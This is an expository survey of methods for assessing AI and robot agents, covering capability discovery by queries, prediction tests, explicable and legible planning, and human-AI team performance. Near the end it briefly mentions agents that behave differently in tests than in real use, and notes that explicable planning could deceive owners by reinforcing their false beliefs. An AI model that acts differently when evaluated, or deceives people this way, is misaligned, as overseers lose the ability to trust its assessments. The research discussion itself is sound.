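As an invented example, suppose the owner's vocabulary has two statements, "the tank has water" and "the kitchen is clean", and the robot accepts one instruction, "mop". For each statement, mopping may require it to be true, require it to be false, or not depend on it. Mopping may also make it true, make it false, or leave it alone. Two of these nine combinations are redundant, because making a statement true changes nothing if it already had to be true, and the same goes for false. The module therefore has seven options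 for each statement, and 7 × 7 = 49 possible descriptions of mopping.

In the first query, the robot starts with a full tank and a dirty kitchen and is told to mop. It finishes with an empty tank and a clean kitchen. Only two of the seven options for the tank fit this result.

| Before mopping, the tank | Mopping | Fits the result? |
|---|---|---|
| must have water | empties it | Yes |
| must have water | leaves it as it was | No |
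| must be empty | fills it | No |
| must be empty | leaves it as it was | No |
| may be full or empty | fills it | No |
| may be full or empty | leaves it empty | Yes |
| may be full or empty | leaves it as it was | No |

Two options also remain for the kitchen, since mopping makes it clean and may or may not require it to be dirty first. That leaves 2 × 2 = 4 descriptions, so one query has removed the other 45.

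The module next starts the robot with an empty tank and a dirty kitchen. The robot completes no steps, so mopping requires water. Finally, the module starts the robot with a full tank and a clean kitchen. The robot mops anyway, so the kitchen doesn't have to be dirty. One description is left after three queries.

### Choosing queries when there are too many descriptions to list

With f statements and a instructions, there are 7^(f·a) possible descriptions. Two instructions and five statements already give 7¹⁰, or about 282 million.

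The module starts with an empty description and settles one detail at a time, which avoids listing every possible description. For example, it may consider whether mopping requires water, an empty tank, or neither. For two of these candidates, it looks for a situation and a plan for which they predict different results. This search is a planning problem with disagreement as the goal, so ordinary planning software can solve it. The agent then carries out the plan, and the module discards any candidate that predicted the wrong result, along with every full description that contains it. In the case with 282 million descriptions, ruling out "mopping requires an empty tank" removes 81 million of them.

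Sometimes the agent can't complete the plan because of a condition the module doesn't yet account for, so the module can't discard either candidate. It then searches for a situation in which the failed instruction works, and checks the additional facts one by one to find which of them matter.

Verma and colleagues prove that this process ends and that every remaining description is equivalent to the agent's true behaviour. The proof assumes that the same instruction always has the same result in the same situation, and that the user's vocabulary can express the agent's conditions and effects.

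The researchers tested the method on agents from ten standard planning problems and two simulated games. In the games, the module received only pictures, so the researchers wrote image classifiers to check each statement. The method found the correct description in every reported case. In the table, the number of details is the number of statements times the number of instructions, doubled because each statement can appear in both the conditions and the effects.

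| Agent | Statements | Instructions | Details to settle | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 9 | 4 | 72 | 48 |
| Logistics (delivering packages) | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 |
| Rovers (collecting samples) | 82 | 9 | 1,476 | 370 |
| Freecell (a card game) | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 |
| Sokoban, from pictures | 35 | 3 | 210 | 201 |
| Doors, from pictures | 10 | 2 | 40 | 252 |

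In the ten planning problems, the module needed fewer queries than there were details, because one answer can settle several details. Doors is an exception, with 252 queries for 40 details, so a small vocabulary doesn't guarantee a small number of queries. A few hundred simulator runs are still practical, whereas the number of possible descriptions of the Freecell agent has more than 800 digits.

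### Capabilities that nobody listed

A user may learn little about what an agent can achieve from a list of its instructions. In a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, the hero, Link, has to defeat the monster Ganon, pick up a key and leave through a door. The agent's instructions are keystrokes, but a user would rather know whether it can defeat Ganon. That depends on which keystrokes the agent can use and how well it plans.

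Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, start by giving an agent random tasks and recording what it does. Their method translates each recorded situation into the user's vocabulary and drops any step that doesn't change the description. Each remaining change becomes a candidate capability. The method then replaces particular objects with placeholders, so that defeating a monster in one cell and defeating it in another count as the same capability.

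The module then uses queries to fill in the missing conditions and effects. The agent has no instruction called "defeat Ganon", so the module gives it a situation with Ganon alive and another without him, and tells it to get from the first to the second in its own way. If the agent succeeds, the module discards the candidate that requires Ganon to be dead already.

This version works despite some gaps in the vocabulary. Link must face Ganon to defeat him, but the vocabulary has no word for the direction Link is facing. The description is still correct because the agent turns Link when necessary. The guarantees require that the agent can always get between any two situations that the user's words describe in the same way. A robot that can't refill its own tank would violate this condition if the vocabulary had no word for water.

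The researchers' test agents either searched for a solution or followed a fixed hand-written policy. Larger game boards required more queries. Fixed-policy agents usually needed more queries than searching agents, because many queries involved situations their policy would never have led them into.

### Did the descriptions help people?

Verma and colleagues also recruited 108 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and explained the rules of the game to them. Half received descriptions of the keystrokes, and half received descriptions of six capabilities the module had discovered. Each person then saw five pairs of pictures and chose, from five options, the sequence of keystrokes or capabilities that would lead from the first picture to the second.

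After quality checks, 41 people remained in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group. People given the capability descriptions got more answers right and answered faster, with a statistically significant difference in speed on all five questions.

This is good evidence that people can read and use the descriptions, but weaker evidence for the module. A plan such as "go to Ganon, defeat him, fetch the key" is much shorter than the same plan in keystrokes, so any sensible list of high-level commands might have helped as much. Giving another group a list written by the game's designer would have tested this. Participants also matched each description to a short summary before answering the questions, which may have made the stiff wording easier to use. They worked out what the agent should do to reach a given picture, not what it would do if left alone.

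### Uncertain outcomes

The methods described so far assume that an instruction always has the same result, which is rarely true of robots. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) gives the example of a café robot that must be at the right table, with an empty arm and a charged battery, to pick up an item. Even then, it has a 70% chance of getting the item, a 20% chance of running out of charge and a 10% chance of changing nothing.

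A user can work out the consequences of her commands from such a description. If she repeats "pick up the can" until the robot either has the can or runs out of charge, she gets the can in 78% of cases (0.7/0.9) and a flat battery in the other 22%.

The module first determines which outcomes are possible, ignoring how likely they are, which keeps the number of candidate descriptions finite. A fixed list of steps no longer works as a query because the robot may deviate from it at any step, so the module gives the robot rules such as "if there is an item on the table and the arm is empty, pick up the item". The robot follows the rules several times (five in the experiments), and the module estimates each outcome's probability from how often it occurred across all queries.

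The researchers tested this on five simulated agents, including a Fetch robot serving in a café. They used a single training problem with at most seven objects and then checked the descriptions in larger settings. On the four agents where they could compare their method with GLIB, an earlier method that sets the agent distant goals, theirs needed at most 4% as many samples to reach the same accuracy. It was also faster on three of the four, while GLIB was slightly faster on the other, a warehouse robot with only two capabilities.

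The probabilities approach their exact values only as the number of repetitions grows. An outcome with a 10% chance has a 59% chance of not appearing in five attempts, so the module cannot replace a long search for rare harms.

*Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity*, a workshop paper by Verma, Karia and colleagues (2023), combines uncertain outcomes with the discovery of unlisted capabilities.

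### Reassessing only what changed

Most software updates change only part of a robot's behaviour, so the module usually doesn't need to run all its queries again. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) describes how to decide what to retest, using the old description and a short record of the updated agent's behaviour.

In one example, a rover could once collect a rock sample with a half-full battery, but after an update it needs a full charge. Mission planners who don't know this would send the rover out with too little charge, and it would come back with too few samples.

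New abilities are easy to notice. If the record shows the rover doing something the old description rules out, the description must be wrong. Lost abilities don't show up this way, because a rover that can no longer sample with a half-full battery just doesn't do it. The researchers therefore look for detours. If the rover recharges before sampling, although the old description allows it to sample at once, one of its abilities has probably got worse. The module then retests the first instruction on which the two plans differ. When told to sample with a half-full battery, the rover completes no steps, which confirms that it has lost that ability.

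The inference from detours works only if the agent always takes the shortest route it can. A robot that dawdles would raise false alarms.

The researchers tested the method on six planning problems, with a record of ten steps for each. When half the details had changed, the new method needed 61 queries on the Rovers problem to reach the same accuracy as the original method did with 316. On Gripper, it needed 6.5 queries instead of 15.

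These savings reduce accuracy because the method retests only details that look suspicious. If the ten recorded steps don't reveal a change, the outdated detail stays in the description. With large changes, accuracy was still at least 70% in five of the six problems, but an owner can't tell which parts are wrong. Nayyar and colleagues leave open how large an update has to be before it makes more sense to start again. After a major update, a full reassessment seems safer, given that it takes only a few hundred simulated runs.

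### Language-model agents

The early versions covered fairly simple agents and could describe them only with plain lists of conditions. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents built on language models and vision-language models. These agents accept open-ended goals and may pursue them differently each time.

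A capability is defined by its intent, the short-term result the agent tries to achieve, such as "the kitchen is clean". The description also covers everything that may happen while the agent tries. For example, a robot may attempt to clean a location if it has a vacuum cleaner and is either charged or at its charger. In half of the attempts it cleans the location and runs out of charge, in a quarter it cleans the location and ends up at the charger, and in a quarter it runs out of charge without cleaning anything. The description also includes any unwanted effect that the vocabulary has a word for.

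The module maintains two descriptions that both fit all the results so far. The pessimistic description covers only situations in which the agent has tried the capability. The optimistic description extends each observed pattern of results to every situation where the agent hasn't produced a different one. If the vocabulary has ten statements, there are 1,024 possible situations, and after trials in 20 of them the pessimistic description covers only those 20. Each new query leads the agent to situations where the two descriptions predict very different results. The process stops when time runs out or when recent queries have added nothing. The user then receives the pessimistic description, which is a sensible default for safety because it includes only observed results.

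Bramblett and colleagues report that the method revealed surprising gaps in what such agents can do. They tested only intents that consist of a single statement, and left it to future work to ask users which intents matter to them.

Testers who can't build such a description may have to choose from existing tests, since running a language-model agent on all of them is expensive. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares ways of choosing, including one that favours tasks that only some earlier agents solved. A task that every agent solves doesn't help rank them, just as a query on which all candidate descriptions agree doesn't help the module. But an owner can't use a ranking to predict when her own agent will fail.

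### What a correct description can leave out

If the owner's vocabulary has no word for the state of the power sockets, the module can produce an accurate description of mopping that never mentions water on them. Verma and colleagues prove a version of this for uncertain outcomes. When the vocabulary is incomplete, the description includes only things that are possible, but it may omit things the agent can do or cause.

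A missing condition is more confusing. If the description has no word for water, the robot seems to mop sometimes and fail at other times in the same situation. A description with probabilities might then give mopping a 60% success rate, even though it always works with a full tank and never with an empty one. The 60% would depend on how often the tank was full during the test.

Words can also be inaccurate. Verma and colleagues define "block a is on block b" to require only that a is higher than b and vertically aligned with it, so the top block in a tower counts as being on every block below it.

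These gaps are a serious weakness for finding side effects, because the owner has to think of the sockets before the test begins, whereas when she gives feedback on a robot's behaviour she only has to notice that they are wet. However, extra words add fairly little work. For a robot with nine instructions, one more statement adds 18 details, so a manufacturer could supply a long list of household facts and let the owner read only the parts she cares about. In the experiments, the vocabularies came from the researchers or from existing planning systems, so the studies don't show how well ordinary users would choose their own.

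The description is also only as accurate as the simulator. If simulated water never spreads across the floor, no query will show it reaching the sockets. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that simulator errors carry over into the description, and suggest that others could verify simulators separately. Testing the real robot would avoid this problem, but some queries are dangerous, and nobody has yet worked out when it is safe to pose them outside a simulator. The version for language-model agents also has to return to earlier situations at will, which is impossible in a real kitchen.

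Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove that black-box testing can't in general certify that a system follows a rule in all cases, because its errors may all lie in a small set that nobody tested. For example, 30 yes-or-no facts can combine into about a billion situations. If an agent fails in 1,000 of them, 1,000 random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, and by their result even a clever tester needs on the order of a million queries.

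This doesn't contradict the guarantee in *Asking the Right Questions*, which assumes that one short list of conditions governs each instruction everywhere. Wu and colleagues conclude that meaningful guarantees need some such structure. The assumption is reasonable for a planning program that works from such lists, but a language model might not follow one. It might, for example, mop every room except those whose names begin with S. The pessimistic description is safer here because it doesn't extend to untested situations.

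Finally, an agent may behave differently in a test than in use. Bramblett and colleagues formally define an agent as something whose behaviour depends only on the situation and the intent. An agent that can tell a simulator from a real home, or that changes its behaviour after watching other agents, as Vaid's did, doesn't fit this definition, and more queries in the same simulator wouldn't reveal how its behaviour differs in use. Most queries also specify what the agent should do or achieve. They can show that a robot can mop around a socket when instructed to, but its owner will usually just tell it to clean the kitchen, and it may then mop straight across it.

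## Testing whether people can predict the system's actions

An owner who tells her robot only to clean the kitchen has to guess where it will start, how close it will get to the socket and whether it will finish. A prediction test checks directly whether a system matches a person's expectations. The tester asks the person what the system will do, then compares her answer with what it does.

### How well people predict current systems

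Recent evidence suggests that people predict robots poorly even when they know how often the robots succeed. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied robot foundation models, general-purpose programs that control a robot from everyday instructions. The researchers recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. Each participant judged 16 tasks from published evaluations, such as moving a tea bottle to the refrigerator. Before each task, they saw a picture of the scene and some combination of the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely failure, and its actual success rate and typical failure on a similar task. They then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing, chosen at random according to its real success rate.

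The researchers inferred participants' predictions by asking whether they were confident that the robot would succeed. They counted agreement as predicting success and every other answer, including "neutral", as predicting failure. Only the estimated success rate significantly improved accuracy, and participants who saw it were right 61.9% of the time.

This result is weak because someone who predicted success every time would have been right about 66% of the time, the robots' average success rate. Counting neutral answers as predicted failures may have lowered the score. On the other hand, the "estimates" were unusually good, because the researchers took them from measured success rates and presented them as the robot's own. Participants may also have been overconfident, since the average estimate was only about 76% when their confidence was highest.

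Owners also need to predict how a robot will fail, not just whether it will. In a smaller study with a real robot, one of the 14 participants worried that it would drop a soup can on a ceramic floor. Descriptions of likely failures did not improve predictions of success in the online study. They may have helped people foresee how the robot would fail, but the researchers did not score this.

Language-model agents can be just as hard to predict. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), first-time users generally did not know what to expect when they sent an agent a prompt, and they hesitated in case it did far more than they wanted. The researchers call this "prompt gambling". Some users typed only the first step of a task, planning to give the next one later, but the agent treated the first step as the whole task.

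People have consistent ways of guessing what a model can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people seeing a model get something right or wrong and judging where else it might succeed. A program could learn to predict these judgements, but the models' performance did not always match them. For example, a person who has seen a model solve a hard physics problem may trust it with simple arithmetic that it gets wrong. Vafa and colleagues found that more capable models, such as GPT-4, can therefore do worse on the questions people choose to give them, especially when mistakes have serious consequences.

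### How a prediction test works

A tester shows a person some of the agent's behaviour, then describes new situations and asks what the agent will do in each. The tester then runs the agent in those situations and counts the correct predictions. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), for example, people watched three runs of a scripted agent in a grid world and the first 19 moves of another run, then predicted the next five moves. The researchers asked for only five to avoid tiring the participants.

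A raw score does not show how much the person learned from what she saw. She might have guessed most of the answers anyway, as the robot study illustrates. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) deals with this by testing the same predictor twice. In the first round, the predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a new question about the same text, and predicts the model's next answer. In the second round, the predictor also sees the model's explanation of its first answer. The effect of the explanation is

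gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

If a person gets 30 of 50 predictions right without explanations and 36 right with them, the gain is 12 percentage points. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies this measure to people and language models. A negative gain means that the explanations misled the predictor. A gain near zero may mean that the explanations are useless or that the first-round score was already close to perfect. People may also improve because they think about the question twice, so a careful tester would give a control group a second attempt without an explanation.

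The new situations have to be ones that the explanation bears on. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A user would infer that the model will also say starfish swim. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled her about the model. A question about camels would not reveal this, because the explanation implies nothing about camels.

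When a system's behaviour is open-ended, testers need to ask people to predict particular features of it rather than every detail. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a news summary, but a reader may be able to predict that a summary of an article on the 2024 Olympics will mention the opening ceremony. Similarly, a tester can ask a robot's owner whether it will wet an electrical socket instead of asking her to draw its path.

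Explanations from language models did badly in a recent test of this kind. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five language models of different strengths as predictors. Two models' ordinary explanations of their own behaviour did not help these predictors. After the researchers trained the two models to explain themselves, the explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones less accurate. The trained models' statements about what would change their behaviour were confident and specific but often wrong. The test had no human predictors, so it does not show whether people would also be misled. Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan (2024), in *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making*, consider studies with human participants the most reliable way to evaluate a system designed to interact with people.

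*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) compares what people expect of coding agents with how they judge them afterwards. Participants predict which of three agents will do best, read replays of the agents at work and then rank them again. A changed ranking means the agents surprised them, but it does not show which agent wrote the best code.

### Choosing the behaviour to show

A minute of ordinary driving may show little more than a car on an empty road. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, therefore show people the moments when the choice of action matters most. They use the same kind of critical state as Brown and colleagues' alignment test, where the best action is worth much more than the average one:

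max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t.

Here Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the long-run reward for taking action a in state s, and t is a threshold. The researchers group similar critical states and show the most critical one from each group to avoid repeating the same near-collision.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, instead measure importance as the gap between the best and the worst action:

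I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

The two measures can differ on which states are important. Suppose the four available actions are worth 10, 10, 10 and −50 in one state, and 10, −10, −10 and −10 in another. The average is −5 in both, so both states score 15 on the first measure. On the second, they score 60 and 20, so the first state looks much more important, although three of its four actions are equally good. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure makes less sense when there are many possible actions, since one terrible option that the agent would never consider can determine the score.

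The HIGHLIGHTS program scans 50 simulated games and keeps five clips around the most important moments. A second version keeps the clips more varied by comparing each new moment with the most similar saved clip and replacing that clip only if the new moment is more important.

Amir and Amir tested the clips with three agents that played a version of Pac-Man. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a 10-cent bonus for picking the better player. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips from a game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were particularly misleading because the best agent took risks early in the game, which made it look reckless. In a second experiment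 with 48 people, the more varied clips improved choices between the two weakest agents, the hardest pair to tell apart.

A person can recognise the better player without knowing which way it will turn next, so this did not test prediction. Amir and Amir suggest testing predictions in future work. Their results show why a tester should not rely on participants' confidence. When comparing the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of training, participants in the first experiment chose the better player more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident.

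Huang and colleagues came closer to a prediction test by asking people when they would take control. Sixty participants judged two driving policies with similar crash rates, one crash per 700 steps and one per 640. But the worse policy failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. One group saw critical states, another saw random states and a third watched a minute of driving. Only the people who had seen critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one. They also tended to trust the better policy more, but that difference was not statistically significant.

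However, people who saw critical states were less likely than the other groups to take control from either policy, including the worse one, which they had better information about. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the other groups' extra interventions were necessary.

Missing critical states are harder to notice than wrong actions. In an earlier experiment, Huang and colleagues showed 72 people hand-picked states from the video game Pong with different errors. Seeing the agent move the wrong way in a critical state sharply reduced people's trust, but leaving out a state that should have been critical did not significantly lower their ratings. A car whose policy gives no weight to pedestrians would leave them out of its critical states, and its passenger would have to notice that they were missing.

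The problem arises because both methods rely on the agent's own estimates of what matters. A robot that has no penalty for wet sockets assigns them no importance, so a summary might never include one. A badly trained agent's estimates may also be wrong, which makes its summary least reliable when the user most needs a warning. Amir and Amir propose combining importance estimates from several agents, which would help if the agents do not all have the same gap.

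### Tests of reward understanding

A person who knows what a robot is trying to achieve may be able to predict its behaviour in situations that no clip covers. Sanneman and Shah proposed four tests of whether people understand an agent's reward function.

| Test | What the person does | Example for a cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Describes the reward in her own words | "It wants clean floors and avoids stairs" |
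| Feature selection | Picks the features that affect the reward from a list | Picks dirt and stairs, but not sockets |
| Preferences | Chooses the option the robot would prefer | Chooses a clean floor with a wet socket over a dirty floor with a dry one |
| Best demonstration | Shows the behaviour that would earn the most reward | Draws the route the robot should take under its reward |

In all four tests, the correct answer depends on the robot's reward, not on what the person would prefer. REVEALE's testers judge whether the reward is right, but a person taking these tests can get a perfect score for understanding a reward she dislikes. The same person can also do well on one test and poorly on another. She may choose correctly between two routes without being able to explain why, or list every feature and still misjudge how the robot trades one off against another.

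A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), used tests of this kind to compare several types of explanation. When rewards had more features, people understood them less well and found the task more demanding. Telling people the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, but giving them all or nearly all of the details increased their workload. Abstractions were the next most effective, and they reduced workload when the reward was complicated. For example, a manufacturer could tell an owner that the robot "avoids damage" instead of listing its penalties for sockets, rugs and vases. That would be easier to remember but would not help her predict which of these the robot would damage to protect another.

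Understanding a robot's reward is also not enough to predict its actions if it pursues that reward badly. An owner may know that the robot gets a large penalty for falling down the stairs but not foresee that it will misjudge where they begin.

### Making the robot do what people expect

A designer can also change the robot's behaviour to fit the person's mental model. This approach is called explicable planning. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, give the example of a robot that has to darken a room. Breaking the light bulbs may be its cheapest option if it has trouble moving around, but people expect it to close the blinds or switch off the lights. Their robot looks for the plan π that minimises

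cost(π) + α · dist(π, π_H),

where π_H is the plan the person expects, dist measures how different the two plans are and α sets how much that difference matters.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with a robot that builds towers from blocks. The blocks look alike, but some are heavier and take the robot more effort to lift. In a simplified version with invented numbers, two light blocks are stacked on one side of the table and a heavy block is on the other. An onlooker expects the robot to put the single block on top of the pair, which takes one move. But moving the heavy block takes 5 units of effort and moving a light one takes 1, so moving both light blocks onto the heavy one takes less effort. The two plans have no actions in common, so the distance between them is 1.

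| Plan | Moves | Cost | Distance | Total if α = 2 | Total if α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move both light blocks | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Move the heavy block | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Once α exceeds 3, the robot chooses the expected plan, which is 3 units worse than the optimal plan. Painting the heavy block red could avoid this loss, because the onlooker would understand why the robot leaves it alone. In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) see such explanations as a complement to explicable planning, but point out that they add to the person's mental load and are sometimes impossible to communicate.

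In the real block-building experiment, 13 people watched videos of eight problems and marked which actions they could make sense of. On average, they could make sense of 98% of the actions in the explicable plans and 78% in the optimal ones. They rated the explicable plans 9.65 on average on a ten-point scale of comprehensibility, and the optimal plans 6.92. The researchers had picked problems where the optimal plan was likely to look odd, so the difference would probably be smaller in everyday use. In separate simulations with a rover, taking expectations into account made plans between 0.4% and 12% longer.

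Kulkarni and colleagues measure the distance in three ways. The first compares the sets of actions A and B in the two plans:

distance = 1 − (number of actions in both) / (number of actions in either).

This distance ignores the order of actions, so a car that signals after changing lanes has a distance of 0 from one that signals first. The researchers also compared the situations the plans pass through and the links where one action makes the next possible. They had 20 licensed drivers mark each action of a simulated car as explicable or not, then trained a program to predict the share of explicable actions from the three distances.

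People then rated the car's explicable plans above its most efficient ones in all 13 test problems. The explicable plan was less efficient in seven of these problems and equally efficient in the other six, so the car could often meet people's expectations without losing efficiency.

A delivery robot needed a higher-cost plan to match people's expectations in all eight of its test problems. Its lowest-cost plan was to carry a drink and an electronic device on the same tray, but people expected it to make separate trips in case the drink spilled. The higher-cost plan may be the better choice here. Unlike the person watching the blocks, who doesn't know their weight as the robot does, the person watching the tray is worried about damage that the robot's cost doesn't adequately reflect. An unexpected plan can therefore be a sign that the robot's objective is incomplete.

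The approach also requires knowing what people expect, and people may disagree. When Kulkarni and colleagues asked the 20 drivers how the car should behave at a four-way stop, the drivers split 15 to 5, so a car that follows the majority would still surprise five of them.

An explicable plan does not have to be predictable either. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines behaviour as explicable if it fits any plan the person expects, and as more predictable if she thinks the robot could continue in fewer ways. If the owner would accept the robot starting with either the kitchen or the hall, neither choice looks strange, but she cannot tell which one it will make. The participants in the block-building study judged whether actions made sense after seeing them, which is easier than predicting them.

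### Predictable and legible motion

When a person doesn't know a robot's goal, the most predictable movement may not be the most informative. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call a motion predictable if it matches what a person who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets a person make the opposite inference, from the motion to the goal, quickly and correctly.

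Suppose a robot arm is reaching for one of two equally distant glasses, one ahead to the left and the other ahead to the right. An observer who assumes that the arm moves efficiently will expect it to go straight to its target. But near the start, the straight path to the right-hand glass also brings the arm closer to the left-hand one. If the arm first swings out to the right, the observer can tell sooner that it is reaching for the right-hand glass.

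In a simple version of the researchers' model, the probability of a goal G, if all goals are equally likely at the start, is proportional to

exp(V_G(start) − V_G(now)),

where V_G is the lowest cost of reaching G from the given position. Put the glasses 12 decimetres ahead and 5 to either side, and let the cost be the distance in decimetres. After the arm has moved 3.25 decimetres along the straight path, the right-hand glass has a probability of 77%. If it instead moves the same distance at a wider angle, to a point 3 decimetres to the right and 1.25 ahead, the probability is 92%. The whole path is then about 9% longer.

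Dragan and colleagues ran experiments that supported the model and confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict. A tester therefore has to measure them separately. She can test predictability by telling people which glass the arm will reach for and asking them to predict its path. For legibility, she can stop a video partway through and ask which glass the arm is reaching for.

In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far a robot could exaggerate its motion by departing from the expected path, and tested the results with novices. More exaggerated motions made the robot's goal significantly clearer within the limit, but beyond it people found the motion confusing and became less confident that they knew the goal.

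### Satisfaction and harmful predictability

Users' opinions about whether an explanation helped can be misleading, though they are easier to collect than predictions. In the robot study by Sheidlower and colleagues, between 63% and 84% of participants found each of the four types of information useful. The success rate on a similar task was the most popular, at 84%, but it did not significantly improve their predictions. Participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* also spoke kindly of agents that had failed at their tasks, although novelty may explain some of this. Satisfaction cannot replace a prediction score, but it still matters because people may ignore an explanation they dislike.

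A person can get a high prediction score even when the system behaves badly, like the owner who correctly expects her robot to soak the socket again. Her prediction is useful because she can cover the socket or stop the robot. In the Pong experiment, people who had seen the agent make a wrong move trusted it less and were more willing to take control.

Training a robot to meet people's expectations is also risky because the distance term in explicable planning rewards agreement with their beliefs even when those beliefs are false. Kulkarni and colleagues note that, at the extreme, an agent could deceive people by conforming to their wrong expectations or reinforcing them. For example, an owner might wrongly believe that her robot can detect water. If the robot slows down near the sink because she expects it to, it will strengthen that belief, and she may then trust it near a puddle in the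 hall.

A tester can detect predictable harm by asking the person, for each situation, what the robot will do and whether they would accept it. To detect a false belief, the tester needs a situation where the belief leads to a wrong prediction, such as a puddle where the robot has no other reason to slow down.

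## Measuring results with a person working with or supervising the system

An owner who correctly predicts that her robot will soak an electrical socket benefits only if she then covers the socket or stops the robot. To find out whether she does, a tester has to measure team performance, the result the person and the system reach together. The system's own score is a poor substitute because the person decides which outputs to use and may catch some errors and miss others.

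### When a more accurate program makes the team worse

In a made-up example, a pharmacist handles 100 prescriptions a day with a program that recommends approving or rejecting each one. She can accept a recommendation at once or spend three minutes checking the prescription herself, which always gives the right answer. The program gets 90 of the 100 right. All ten errors concern children's doses, and 15 of the prescriptions are for children. She has noticed this, so she checks those 15 and accepts the rest. Together they get all 100 right, and the checking takes her 45 minutes.

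The hospital then installs an update that is right about 95 prescriptions, but its five errors can be in any prescription. The pharmacist keeps checking the children's prescriptions, where she now catches an average of 0.75 errors a day and misses the other 4.25. To catch them all, she would have to check every prescription, which would take five hours.

| Program | Right on its own | Right with her 15 checks | Checks needed to catch every error |
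|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90 | 100 | 15 |
| Update with scattered errors | 95 | 95.75 | 100 |
| Update with errors only in children's doses | 95 | 100 | 15 |

The two updates are equally accurate, so a hospital that compared only accuracy would have no reason to prefer the second. Accuracy does not measure what Bansal et al. (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call compatibility, which is how well an update fits the experience users had with the old version. One measure is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. The update with scattered errors scores 95%, but nearly all of the missing 5% are adult prescriptions, which the pharmacist has learned not to check. The other update scores 100% if its five errors are among the old version's ten.

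Bansal et al. found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They propose penalizing each new error during training, which lets a developer give up some accuracy for compatibility. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* describes an experiment in which team performance fell after an update in the 75th round contradicted what people had learned about the program. Where compatibility would reduce accuracy too much, Microsoft suggests explaining to users how the program has changed.

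Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, studied a program's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. In their experiments, people formed better mental models of the program when the boundary was simple to describe and the program erred consistently on the same side of it. "It gets children's doses wrong" is simple but only fairly consistent, since the old version gets five of the 15 right. A pharmacist would find it harder to learn that a program errs on heavy patients under 40 who take two particular drugs.

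The example depends on the pharmacist having 45 minutes to spare. When she has no time to check anything, the team's result is the same as the program's, and each update beats the old version by five prescriptions. A test in a quiet office could therefore rank the versions differently from a test on a busy ward.

### Partners in games

The pharmacist's program only gives advice. When a person and an agent act at the same time, each also has to adjust to the other's movements, and the agent may never have learned to do this with people.

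In 2019 Micah Carroll and colleagues tested game-playing agents with human partners in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and deliver soups. Such agents often train with copies of themselves, a method called self-play. Agents trained this way scored very well with another copy but worse with a person, who may not follow the routine the copies have learned, such as who steps aside at the counter and who fetches the plate. The researchers also trained agents with a program that imitated recorded human play. These agents did better with people than the self-play agents did, although their advantage was smaller than when the partner was the imitation program.

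Hosea Siu and colleagues found in 2021 that a team's score may not reflect how people feel about working with a system. They used *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. People played with one agent that followed hand-written rules and another that had learned the game through training. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but the players clearly preferred the rule-based agent and generally viewed the learned one negatively.

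Those preferences matter mainly when players can choose their partner. A player who dislikes an agent may then stop using it, and the score they reached together in the test would no longer predict the results of actual use.

Both studies used small games and agents that could not talk to their partners, so they provide little evidence about how well people work with today's language-model agents. The problem with the test method remains, however, because an agent can score well alone or with a copy of itself and still score poorly with a person.

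### What people expected to gain, and what they gained

A tester can measure how a system affects people's work by randomly assigning who uses it, or for which tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran such a trial in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they already knew well, using AI tools for some tasks but not others.

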